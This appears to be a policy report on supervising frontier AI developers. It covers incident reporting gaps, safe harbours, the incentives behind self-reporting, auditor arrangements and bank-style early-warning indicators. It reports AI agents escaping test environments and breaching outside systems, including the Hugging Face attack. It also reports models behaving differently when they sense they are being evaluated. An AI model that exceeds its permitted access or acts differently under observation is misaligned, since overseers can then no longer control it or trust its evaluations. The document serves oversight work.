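| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | Not given | Not given | 10 September or later | Not given |
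| Anthropic models and three outside organisations | From April | Not given | Not given | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta test breach | Not given | Not given | Not given | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | Meta |
| More than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, as California alleges | During testing | Not given | By 16 November | 16 November for the total | OpenAI, to the state's attorney general |

The last row comes from a lawsuit in which California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing", more than it had disclosed publicly (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The Hugging Face attack is one of these incidents. The state also says the company failed to give detailed information on dozens of the others (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

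California sued under its Unfair Competition Law, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state also alleged a public nuisance. None of these accounts mentions a claim that OpenAI broke SB 53's reporting rules, which makes sense if the state thought the main incident was not reportable. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested either side's account.

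### Three reasons a report may not arrive

An event may fall outside the legal definition. This is the best-documented gap, because California officials have said the Hugging Face attack fell outside it. Constantin adds that the similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the state's law either. A legislature can close this gap by changing a few words in the definition.

Developers also miss events. Hugging Face disclosed its breach four days before OpenAI concluded, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. The reporting deadlines run from the developer's discovery, so if all three sets of rules had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California.

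After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR. Outside researchers have since found more incidents. Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped with any of these, because the delay came before the company knew it had something to report. To close this gap, a legislature would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep the records.

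A company may also know about an event and report it late, but the evidence of this from 2026 is thin. The public learned of the Medicare incident of 18 June no earlier than 10 September, at least 84 days later. That delay combines the time OpenAI took to notice the event with the time it then took to tell anyone. Suppose the disclosure came on 10 September. If OpenAI had noticed the event on 20 June, it waited 82 days, which would be a serious failure of candour. If it had noticed on 8 September, it waited two days, which would suggest that its monitoring was poor.

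The same question matters in the California case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment. A company needs better monitoring if it missed the signs, but if it ignored them, it needs a reason to report them and perhaps different managers.

None of the three sets of rules lists the date of discovery among the contents of a report. California and New York ask for the date of the incident, and the EU code asks for its start and end dates, although all their deadlines depend on when the company knew. An office that designs a reporting form could fix this by asking when anyone at the company first saw evidence of the event and when the company concluded it was an incident. If the answers are five weeks apart, the supervisor should ask what happened in between.

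### Systems that regulators do not know about

Even a well-designed form is of little use if the regulator does not know the system exists. Both state laws require a developer to publish a report on a new model when it "deploys" the model, meaning that it makes the model available to third parties for use. Use by the developer's own staff does not count, nor does giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation. A developer could therefore use a model to write most of its software for a year without publishing any document that mentions the model.

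Both states try to cover this with the regular summaries of risk from internal use, but the developer only has to summarise the assessments it has made. If it uses five unreleased models internally and has assessed three, its summary could be accurate without revealing that the other two exist. Officials could not then ask for the logs of those two models, or notice that an incident report should have mentioned one of them.

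One of the two models OpenAI was testing before the Hugging Face attack was not available to the public. A supervisor who read only about released products would have had no reason to ask how OpenAI was containing that model.

A register of internal models would largely solve the problem. It could be short, listing each model's code name, the date staff began using it, the number of agents running on it and the systems those agents can change. The developer would update it whenever it gave a new model access to its internal systems. Companies will worry about leaks, since a list of unreleased models is valuable to rivals and hackers, but officials do not need technical details to know which models to ask about.

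New York's act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement listing their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could probably ask for a list of internal models. It would have to ask for frequent updates, because companies otherwise renew the statement only every two years or after a material change.

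The EU already gets some advance warning. Under the code, companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level of any of their existing models. The code also refers to a notice that developers must send the Commission about their most capable models. It is less clear how these rules apply to a model that a company uses internally and never intends to sell.

### GovAI's recommendations

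GovAI's brief proposes seven changes to incident reporting in US states and the EU. Most would help with one of the three gaps, but one change has a different purpose.

| Recommendation | What it would mainly help with |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Events outside the definition |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Events outside the definition |
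| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Unnoticed events, if investigators find others like them |
| Require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions | Unnoticed events |
| Specify the data that developers must preserve | Unnoticed events, and late reports, since records show when staff knew |
| Test safe harbours for candid, early reports | Late reports |
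| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | Repeats of known failures |

If the AI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July had carried an identifier that Hugging Face could look up, the company might have been able to call OpenAI as soon as it saw the attack. But an agent trying to evade controls could strip off its identifier, so the developer would still need its own records of what its agents did. The attack is therefore a reason to adopt the rules on attribution and data preservation together.

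### Near misses, and the risk of too many reports

A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, with much less harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents and lists what incident data can show, such as whether a safety measure works and what an insurer should charge. It also notes that, as of July 2025, there was no agreed definition of an AI incident.

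The main objection to requiring near-miss reports is that there would be too many of them. An agent that tries to open a file it has no permission to read has arguably had a near miss. If a developer's agents perform 8 million actions a month, and controls block one in 50,000 for exceeding the agent's permissions, the developer would file 160 reports a month, and officials might overlook the two that mattered.

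A supervisor could avoid this by basing reporting requirements on how far an agent got. A company would report within days if an agent reached a system outside the company, whether or not it did any damage. It would have a little longer if the agent got past an internal control but stayed within the company's systems. For blocked attempts, a monthly count and a few examples would be enough. Under these rules, the Hugging Face incident would have required an urgent report in every jurisdiction, without anyone having to estimate how close it came to killing 50 people.

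A developer that reports 80 losses of control may have a worse problem than one that reports three, or it may have looked harder. An authority should therefore not rank companies by the number of near misses they report, at least until it knows how each one searches for them.

### Safe harbours for early reports

A safe harbour is a promise that a company will not face certain legal consequences for information it volunteers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested one for frontier developers because companies may withhold information that could expose them to legal claims. It also suggested that developers who join a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

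The California lawsuit strengthens the case for a safe harbour. According to the state, OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control, and the state then cited that number in its complaint against the company. The state was entitled to do so, and may well have been right to sue. But a lawyer at another developer who read about the lawsuit would probably advise their own company to count fewer events as incidents.

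Existing protections do not go this far. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop a regulator from acting on the facts in it. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but officials can share them with other state agencies and the federal government, according to the section of the law reproduced by Counsel Stack.

A broad safe harbour could let a careless developer avoid penalties by reporting its failures promptly every month without fixing them. It could also leave victims of a breach worse off if it blocked their claims. A narrower version seems better. The state would agree not to use a prompt and complete report as evidence for a penalty, but it could still order the company to fix the problem, and victims could still sue. The protection would lapse if the company left out something it knew or let the same failure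 happen again. GovAI proposes to pilot the idea first, which is sensible because nobody has shown that such a promise would make AI companies more candid.

### The case for starting with light duties

The attack made California's law, SB 53, look weak, but there is a serious argument for starting with a limited law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing the evidence. Developers, who have most of the expertise, design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

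This approach, "trust but verify", comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047. It appeals to legislatures because developers already publish safety frameworks, so requiring them to publish and follow these frameworks adds little burden. The state can also tighten the rules once it knows which practices matter. Similar laws have spread to New York and Illinois.

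Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with an interest in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report's argument should still be judged on its merits, but these moves are relevant because it recommends relying on developers' expertise.

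The argument's weakness is that a light law must produce evidence to justify its limits, and SB 53's mandatory incident reports produced none in the best-known case of 2026. The useful information came from Hugging Face, voluntary investigations by OpenAI and outside groups, and later the attorney general. The law still had some value in its first year because it required other documents, such as safety frameworks and confidential summaries of internal risk. But a reporting threshold that excludes an attack on another company's systems will miss many of the events legislators most need to learn from.

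Ziosi and the other writers call California's law a first step, and they think the state will need to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They do not defend the current threshold. Their argument for caution applies mainly to rules on how developers build and test their models, where a mistake could be expensive and hard to undo. Reporting near misses would cost little by comparison, and a state could drop the requirement if the reports proved useless.

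From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report with anonymised information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first report contains nothing about the breaches of 2026, legislators will have good reason to lower the threshold for reporting incidents.

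## Deciding how far to rely on a self-report, and checking it

A developer's report can arrive on time and still omit important information. Supervisors never have enough staff to check every statement, so they have to work out which ones the developer has a reason to slant and which ones someone can verify at a reasonable cost.

### When it pays to stay silent

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, worked out the basic incentive in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Somebody who has broken a rule can report it and bear a certain cost, or keep quiet and risk a larger penalty. Call the cost of reporting r, the chance of detection p and the penalty for silence s. Silence then costs p × s on average, so a firm that cares only about money reports when

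r < p × s

If the authority keeps r just under p × s, it gets the report and saves the cost of an investigation. It also does not make breaking the rule much more attractive, because the offender expects to pay about the same whether or not it reports.

A hypothetical developer has a turnover of $20 billion. One of its agents has got past an internal control, and reporting this would delay a launch, costing the developer $50 million. The developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the authorities will find out anyway.

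| Penalty for silence | Expected cost of silence | Cost of reporting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.1 million | $50 million | Stay silent |
| 3 per cent of turnover ($600 million) | $60 million | $50 million | Report |

Under the smaller fine, the developer would be better off staying silent even if detection were certain. Under the larger one, it reports if it thinks the chance of detection is above about 8.3 per cent. A supervisor who has no say over fines can still make detection more likely, or reduce what a developer loses by reporting. If every report leads to a stopped launch, firms will have a good reason not to report.

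Daily fines can give a developer less reason to come forward the longer it waits. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main federal bill, would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. At the maximum fine and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the hypothetical developer would have to hide the violation for 500 days before its expected fine matched the $50 million cost of the delay. If it confessed after 100 days, it could owe $100 million in fines on top of that cost. A reduced fine for firms that report late, but before anyone asks, would solve part of this problem.

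The formula omits several factors. If the authorities find out, the launch will probably slip anyway, which raises the expected cost of silence to $65 million under the larger fine and $5.1 million under the smaller one. Customers and investors may punish a cover-up more than the event itself. Dozens of employees may know about the event, and any of them could talk. But managers who expect to leave before anyone finds out have less to fear than the firm does. The formula also covers only events the firm has noticed. A heavy penalty for hiding known events could discourage a firm from looking for them, unless the law also requires it to monitor its systems.

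The formula would not have predicted Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had breached three outside organisations. California's law did not require a report, so Anthropic would not have been fined for staying silent. Reputation or principle must have influenced its decision. But the disclosure came less than two weeks after OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, when many people were looking for similar cases and the chance of discovery had presumably risen.

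### Four kinds of claim

How much a supervisor should rely on a claim depends on how anyone could check it.

| Kind of claim | Example | How to check it | Reliance without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that outsiders can observe | "We published a safety report on the day of release" | Look | High |
| Internal count | "We logged 30 incidents this quarter" | Read the definition, then sample the raw records | Low until the supervisor has seen how the firm counts |
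| Test result | "The model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests" | Rerun some of the tests under different conditions | Moderate for the conditions tested, low beyond them |
| Judgement | "The remaining risk is acceptable" | Ask for the assumptions, and for the views of staff who disagreed | Very low; it is an argument to examine |

A random sample can reveal common errors in an internal count but is likely to miss rare ones. If a supervisor draws 300 records of agents' actions at random and finds no unreported incident, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 actions contain one. If a developer's agents take 8 million actions a month, almost 80,000 of those could still contain unreported incidents. To rule out a rate above 1 in 50,000 with the same confidence, the supervisor would need about 150,000 records with no unreported incident. It would do better to search where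 serious incidents leave traces, such as logs of connections to outside systems.

The supervisor can also test how well the firm detects incidents. Suppose it has 20 harmless fake incidents added to the logs without telling the monitoring team, and the team finds 12. If real incidents are about as hard to spot as the fake ones, the team catches roughly 60 per cent of them, so if it logged 30 real incidents, about 50 probably took place. With only 20 fakes the estimate is rough, but it is much more informative than the firm's own total.

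Unlike financial accounts, a model's test results can depend on who the model thinks is testing it. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behaved differently when the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity they presented to the model. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were dealing with an AI lab's employee. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

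A developer could therefore report its own test honestly and still give too favourable a picture of how the model treats customers. The supervisor should repeat some tests through ordinary customer accounts. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, would go further and sample a model's behaviour when nothing indicates that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, which is a reason to keep the tests and check them against samples of real use.

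Judgements are the hardest to deal with, because a supervisor can verify every fact behind one and still disagree with it. When a developer calls a risk acceptable, the supervisor can at least ask what test result would have led it to decide otherwise. If nobody at the firm can name one, the tests probably had little influence on the decision.

### Do companies that own up behave better?

The US Environmental Protection Agency has long reduced penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that had disclosed violations under this programme with similar ones that had not, before and after the disclosure. Regulators later inspected the disclosers less often. The disclosers' compliance and environmental performance also improved, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified.

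This is encouraging, but a supervisor still needs to check a company that confesses. The companies chose to disclose, so they may have differed from the rest in ways that even a careful comparison would miss, such as having a new manager who wanted to clean up. In an earlier study of the same programme, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. That fits Kaplow and Shavell's condition, since a recent inspection makes a firm think detection is more likely. HBOS was open with its supervisor in the sense that it held hundreds of meetings with it, but the supervisor tested little of what it heard.

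The evidence on AI developers is about whether they keep their promises, rather than whether they admit violations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained from them. They set detailed criteria for each commitment and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

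A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its weights well but keeps its security measures private, which is sometimes sensible, would also get a zero. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of broken promises. Documented breaches, such as xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the limit in its own framework, are better evidence that publishing a commitment does not ensure that a company keeps it.

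A supervisor can reward a firm for reporting bad news, especially news that nobody else could have found. It should do this by responding more mildly to the reported event, not by checking the firm less, because the prospect of a check may have prompted the report.

### Who pays the auditor

When a supervisor lacks the staff to check a claim, it can rely on an outside auditor. The best evidence on how to organise such audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

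Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and picked about half of the plants at random for a new system. It changed four things:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
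- independent engineers went back to some plants to repeat the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on being reported as compliant.

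Because the plants were randomly assigned, this is unusually strong evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants received nearly all of them together. The repeat measurements may explain much of the effect, since an auditor who expects a second visit has a reason to be accurate whoever pays the fee.

This lesson is harder to apply to AI for two reasons. An engineer can settle doubts about a chimney reading by measuring again, but two competent teams could test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors who could do the same job, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model well. Random assignment might therefore mean drawing from a list of three, including one that worked for the developer last year. The fixed fee, the central fund and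 the second visit would be easier to copy.

### What each level of assurance needs

An audit can range from a week spent reviewing the company's slides to years of access to its systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers of an audit know how much confidence it justifies. The auditor's access should grow with the level, and can include a model's internals, its training process, the company's use of computing power, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff.

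| Level | What the auditor does | Access | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems for a limited time | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Yes; this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Assesses risks across the company | More non-public information, with less reliance on the company's word | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems and processes | Deeper than AAL-2, by methods that need more research | Not yet |
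| AAL-4 | Rules out any significant deception by the company | Enough to detect false or missing evidence | Not yet |

For example, a developer might claim that none of its agents has reached an outside system since August. At the first level, an auditor might read the incident log and test the barriers around one model. At the second, the auditor could interview the engineers who keep the log, ask for network records the company had not offered, and check whether those records match the log. At the third, the auditor might collect the network data directly and continuously. At the fourth, the auditor would also have to establish that the company was not running agents on other computers and that nobody had altered the records.

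A supervisor should use the levels to match the audit to the decision. The lowest level may be enough for a minor update to a released model. A supervisor should require at least AAL-2 before a developer gives a more capable model wide control over the developer's own systems, because the danger comes as much from the company's practices as from the model. A supervisor should not treat an AAL-2 report as proof that the company told the truth, because under this scheme nobody can yet establish that.

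Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. If an auditor approves a model on the assumption that it has no internet access, the approval would end the day the company connects it. Slow-moving subjects such as governance would get periodic reviews, with an extra one after a new release or a serious incident.

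Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, and some work for a company that insures such systems, so they stand to gain from more auditing. But they also propose rules that would restrict the testing organisations. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from a developer, and have their work inspected by a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies.

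Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, doubts that more access solves the problem. He notes that recent models detect tests and adjust their behaviour, and argues that even full access to the weights and training logs would not be enough to determine what such a model will do. He presents his conclusions as hypotheses, based on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements. His objection applies most to audits that claim to predict a model's behaviour, and less to those that check whether staff read the logs or whether a named person can stop a launch.

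### Four ways to choose an auditor

Most current proposals let the developer choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends this approach in the White House accord, under which companies hire auditors who need no government licence. It argues that specialised auditors can adapt as the technology changes, and that companies avoid the usual faults of state licensing. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that broke its public promise. But the accord sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor who runs only easy tests.

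Fathom (2026), the non-profit that has promoted independent verification in several states, wants the government to license competing verifiers and to revoke a verifier's licence when its work fails in practice. That would discourage careless work where failures are frequent, but catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could go ten years without one and appear to be doing excellent work.

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that a verifier chosen and paid by the developer has a financial reason to be lenient. The Gujarat results support this objection. The institute would require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger has to pay the claims, so it has a better reason to look closely than a verifier paid a fee.

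Insurance also leaves a gap, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If the policy covers $2 billion and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to worry about the other $48 billion. It also has almost no past losses to base a price on. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have been asking governments for permission to exclude AI risks, so some may not want to cover them.

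If the state assigns auditors instead, developers can't choose a lenient one. The state then needs to know who is competent and who has a conflict of interest, in a field where nearly everybody has worked with the same few companies. It also becomes partly responsible for a bad choice.

The other option is to embed outside evaluators in the companies. Dario Amodei proposed this in a September essay that called for slower AI progress, as a way to confirm that a slowdown was real. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

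Chiodo, whom Krywko interviewed, agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and says a million documents are as useless as none. He worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will become friends with the people they assess. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust the company's right to redact, since it would decide what counts as sensitive.

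| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main objection | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Quick to set up; the auditor knows the technology | The auditor depends on the firm for income | Supervisor must approve any dismissal |
| State assigns, from a common fund | The firm can't shop for leniency | Few qualified auditors; the state may match them badly | Fixed fees, and repeat checks by a second team |
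| Evaluators embedded in the firm | They see daily practice and can talk to staff | Friendship and habit dull their judgement | Rotation, with the final rating left to people outside the firm |
| Insurer assesses the firm | The insurer pays if it is wrong | Its loss stops at the policy limit | Higher compulsory cover; separate checks on catastrophic risk |

The evidence favours having the state assign auditors, who are paid from a common fund, because this is the only arrangement here supported by an experiment. It is difficult to start this way because there are few auditors. For the first few years, a supervisor could instead choose from two or three candidates proposed by the developer, and send a second team to repeat part of the work. Embedded evaluators could give the second team leads, but they should not write the verdict, because they are socially close to the people being assessed.

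### Laws and bills in December 2026

California regulates auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them, under two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. AI developers can therefore still assess themselves, even though Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News.

AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may assess whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who held significant responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, in which the state designates "independent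 verification organisations". If somebody sues a company over harm from its model, the fact that it had an audit is relevant but does not decide the case. An earlier version would have shielded audited developers from liability, which would have given them a strong incentive to choose lenient auditors.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bills. On 18 September the governor issued an order that brought the register forward to 2027. He also asked for advice by 16 November on whether to place verifiers inside frontier companies and whether to have them check the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

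The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would make two kinds of audit compulsory, depending on the size of the company. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. Neither the company nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

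A weakness of this kind of audit is that a developer can follow its framework perfectly even if the framework demands little. The bill therefore also adds a tougher duty for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models that only their own staff use.

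The verifier would report at least every six months, and its report would reach the government and the company at the same time, so managers would have no chance to soften it before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to describe what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether that is enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings.

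Other parts of the bill are less reassuring. The company chooses and pays its verifier. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and they would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". This protection may encourage more organisations to become verifiers, but it removes one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful. The remaining checks are the threat of losing the licence and a yearly report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

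The bill has not become law. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, hoped for a hearing there in November. By 1 December his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it. According to Lau and colleagues, her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. These audits would cover the form of growth most likely to weaken a developer's own controls.

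Illinois's law SB 315 takes effect in January. Trahan's version would let stricter state laws stand, so Illinois could keep any requirement in SB 315 that went further than the federal one.

| Measure | What it does about audits | Who chooses the auditor | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 and SB 813 | Regulates auditors; audits remain voluntary | The company | Signed; register and criteria for verifiers due in 2027 |
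| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audits, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The company | In a House committee; under revision |
| White House accord | Promises an external auditor | The company | Voluntary; companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December |
| Connecticut pilot | Lets the state approve up to five verifiers | The company | Enacted in spring 2026 |
| Australian plan | Would require developers to allow independent evaluation | Not settled | Announced on 10 November; no draft law |

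CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the date for the accord, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Australian entry. The Institute for Law and AI describes the Connecticut pilot. Ten developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have also promised to permit some independent testing under the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta have not signed it and that nobody has explained how signatories would enforce it.

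### An industry body to set the standard

Auditors need standards to audit against, and the largest developers want to write them. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's planned name and reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

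The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overrule it, and most brokers who deal with the public have to join. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. No confirmed launch had turned up by early December. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the administration was considering an independent regulator, modeled on FINRA, to vet frontier systems.

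An industry body can still be useful. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* points to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded in December 1979 after the Three Mile Island accident. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69 to 46 per cent in two years. One plant's failure had hurt every company, so each had a reason to watch the others. AI developers are in a similar position after the incidents of 2026. But the nuclear institute worked alongside a federal regulator that could shut a reactor, and nuclear material is much easier to count than software.

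The companies do not all agree, either. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. If Meta stayed out, the members would have to either keep a strict standard that a rival ignored or loosen it, as Anthropic loosened its pause pledge.

A supervisor could adopt the body's technical standards where they are good, since the developers know more than anyone about how to test their models. Before relying on the body's certificates, the supervisor should find out whether the body has its own inspectors, whether it publishes the names of members that fail, and whether it could expel one of its three founders and still pay its staff.

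## Building early-warning indicators and using them

An audit shows how a developer looked while the auditor was there, so a supervisor also needs figures it can check every week or month to decide where to send people next. An early-warning indicator is a measured quantity that tends to move before harm occurs, with a level at which the supervisor must respond. American bank supervisors have screened banks by computer since 1975 and published how often the screening went wrong. Their record is the best available guide to what an AI supervisor could expect.

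### How the FDIC screens banks

Examiners visit most American banks every 12 to 18 months. Between visits, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) uses several statistical models to analyze the financial reports that banks file each quarter.

One of these, SCOR, predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that examiners will give a bank. *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring* (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003) explains that the model uses 12 figures, such as capital, overdue loans and income, each as a share of the bank's assets. It compares recent ratings with accounts from a year earlier to find which figures were associated with poor ratings, then applies the same relationship to the newest accounts.

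For one hypothetical bank, SCOR estimates a 36.5 per cent chance of a 3 rating at the next examination, a 4.9 per cent chance of a 4 and a 0.4 per cent chance of a 5. Together, these give the bank a 41.8 per cent chance of losing its sound rating. FDIC staff had to review any bank whose chance reached 35 per cent.

The Growth Monitoring System gives earlier warning. According to the FDIC's *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter in the agency's history of the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s, it is meant to detect the start of a common pattern. A bank lends aggressively for up to two years and reports excellent profits because the new loans have not had time to go bad. The loans deteriorate over the next year or two, and within another year the bank either fails or changes drastically.

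The system ranks each bank against similar banks on growth, capital, holdings of loans and long-term securities, and use of funding that could be withdrawn quickly. In the FDIC's worked example, growth in total assets accounts for two-thirds of the weight.

### How often the alarms were right

Collier and colleagues tested SCOR against examinations four to six months after the date of each set of accounts. The results for the earlier years come from running the model on old data, because the FDIC built it only in the late 1990s. The percentages below are calculated from their yearly counts.

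| Year of accounts | Banks downgraded | Banks flagged | Correct flags | Share of downgrades caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1,038 | 1,800 | 760 | 73% | 42% |
| 1991 | 714 | 1,170 | 397 | 56% | 34% |
| 1995 | 153 | 108 | 19 | 12% | 18% |
| 2001 | 312 | 196 | 56 | 18% | 29% |
| 1993–2002 | 2,117 | 1,367 | 338 | 16% | 25% |

A bank picked at random in the last period had about a 3 per cent chance of a downgrade, so a flag was still informative. But the model missed five out of six downgrades. Collier and colleagues think it missed them because in prosperous years banks get poor ratings mostly for bad policies and procedures, which do not show up in the accounts until later.

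Later results support them. The FDIC inspector general's *Offsite Reviews of 1- and 2-Rated Institutions* (2019) covers 244 banks that lost their sound ratings in the three years to the end of 2017. SCOR, its variant for fast-growing banks, and the Growth Monitoring System had together flagged 67 of them, or 27 per cent. Other lists and regional staff brought the total to 94. Among the 150 that the FDIC missed, weak management contributed to 72 downgrades and weak board oversight to 44, while an excessive growth strategy contributed to only 11. This matters for an AI supervisor, whose main worry will also be weak controls at firms whose finances look excellent.

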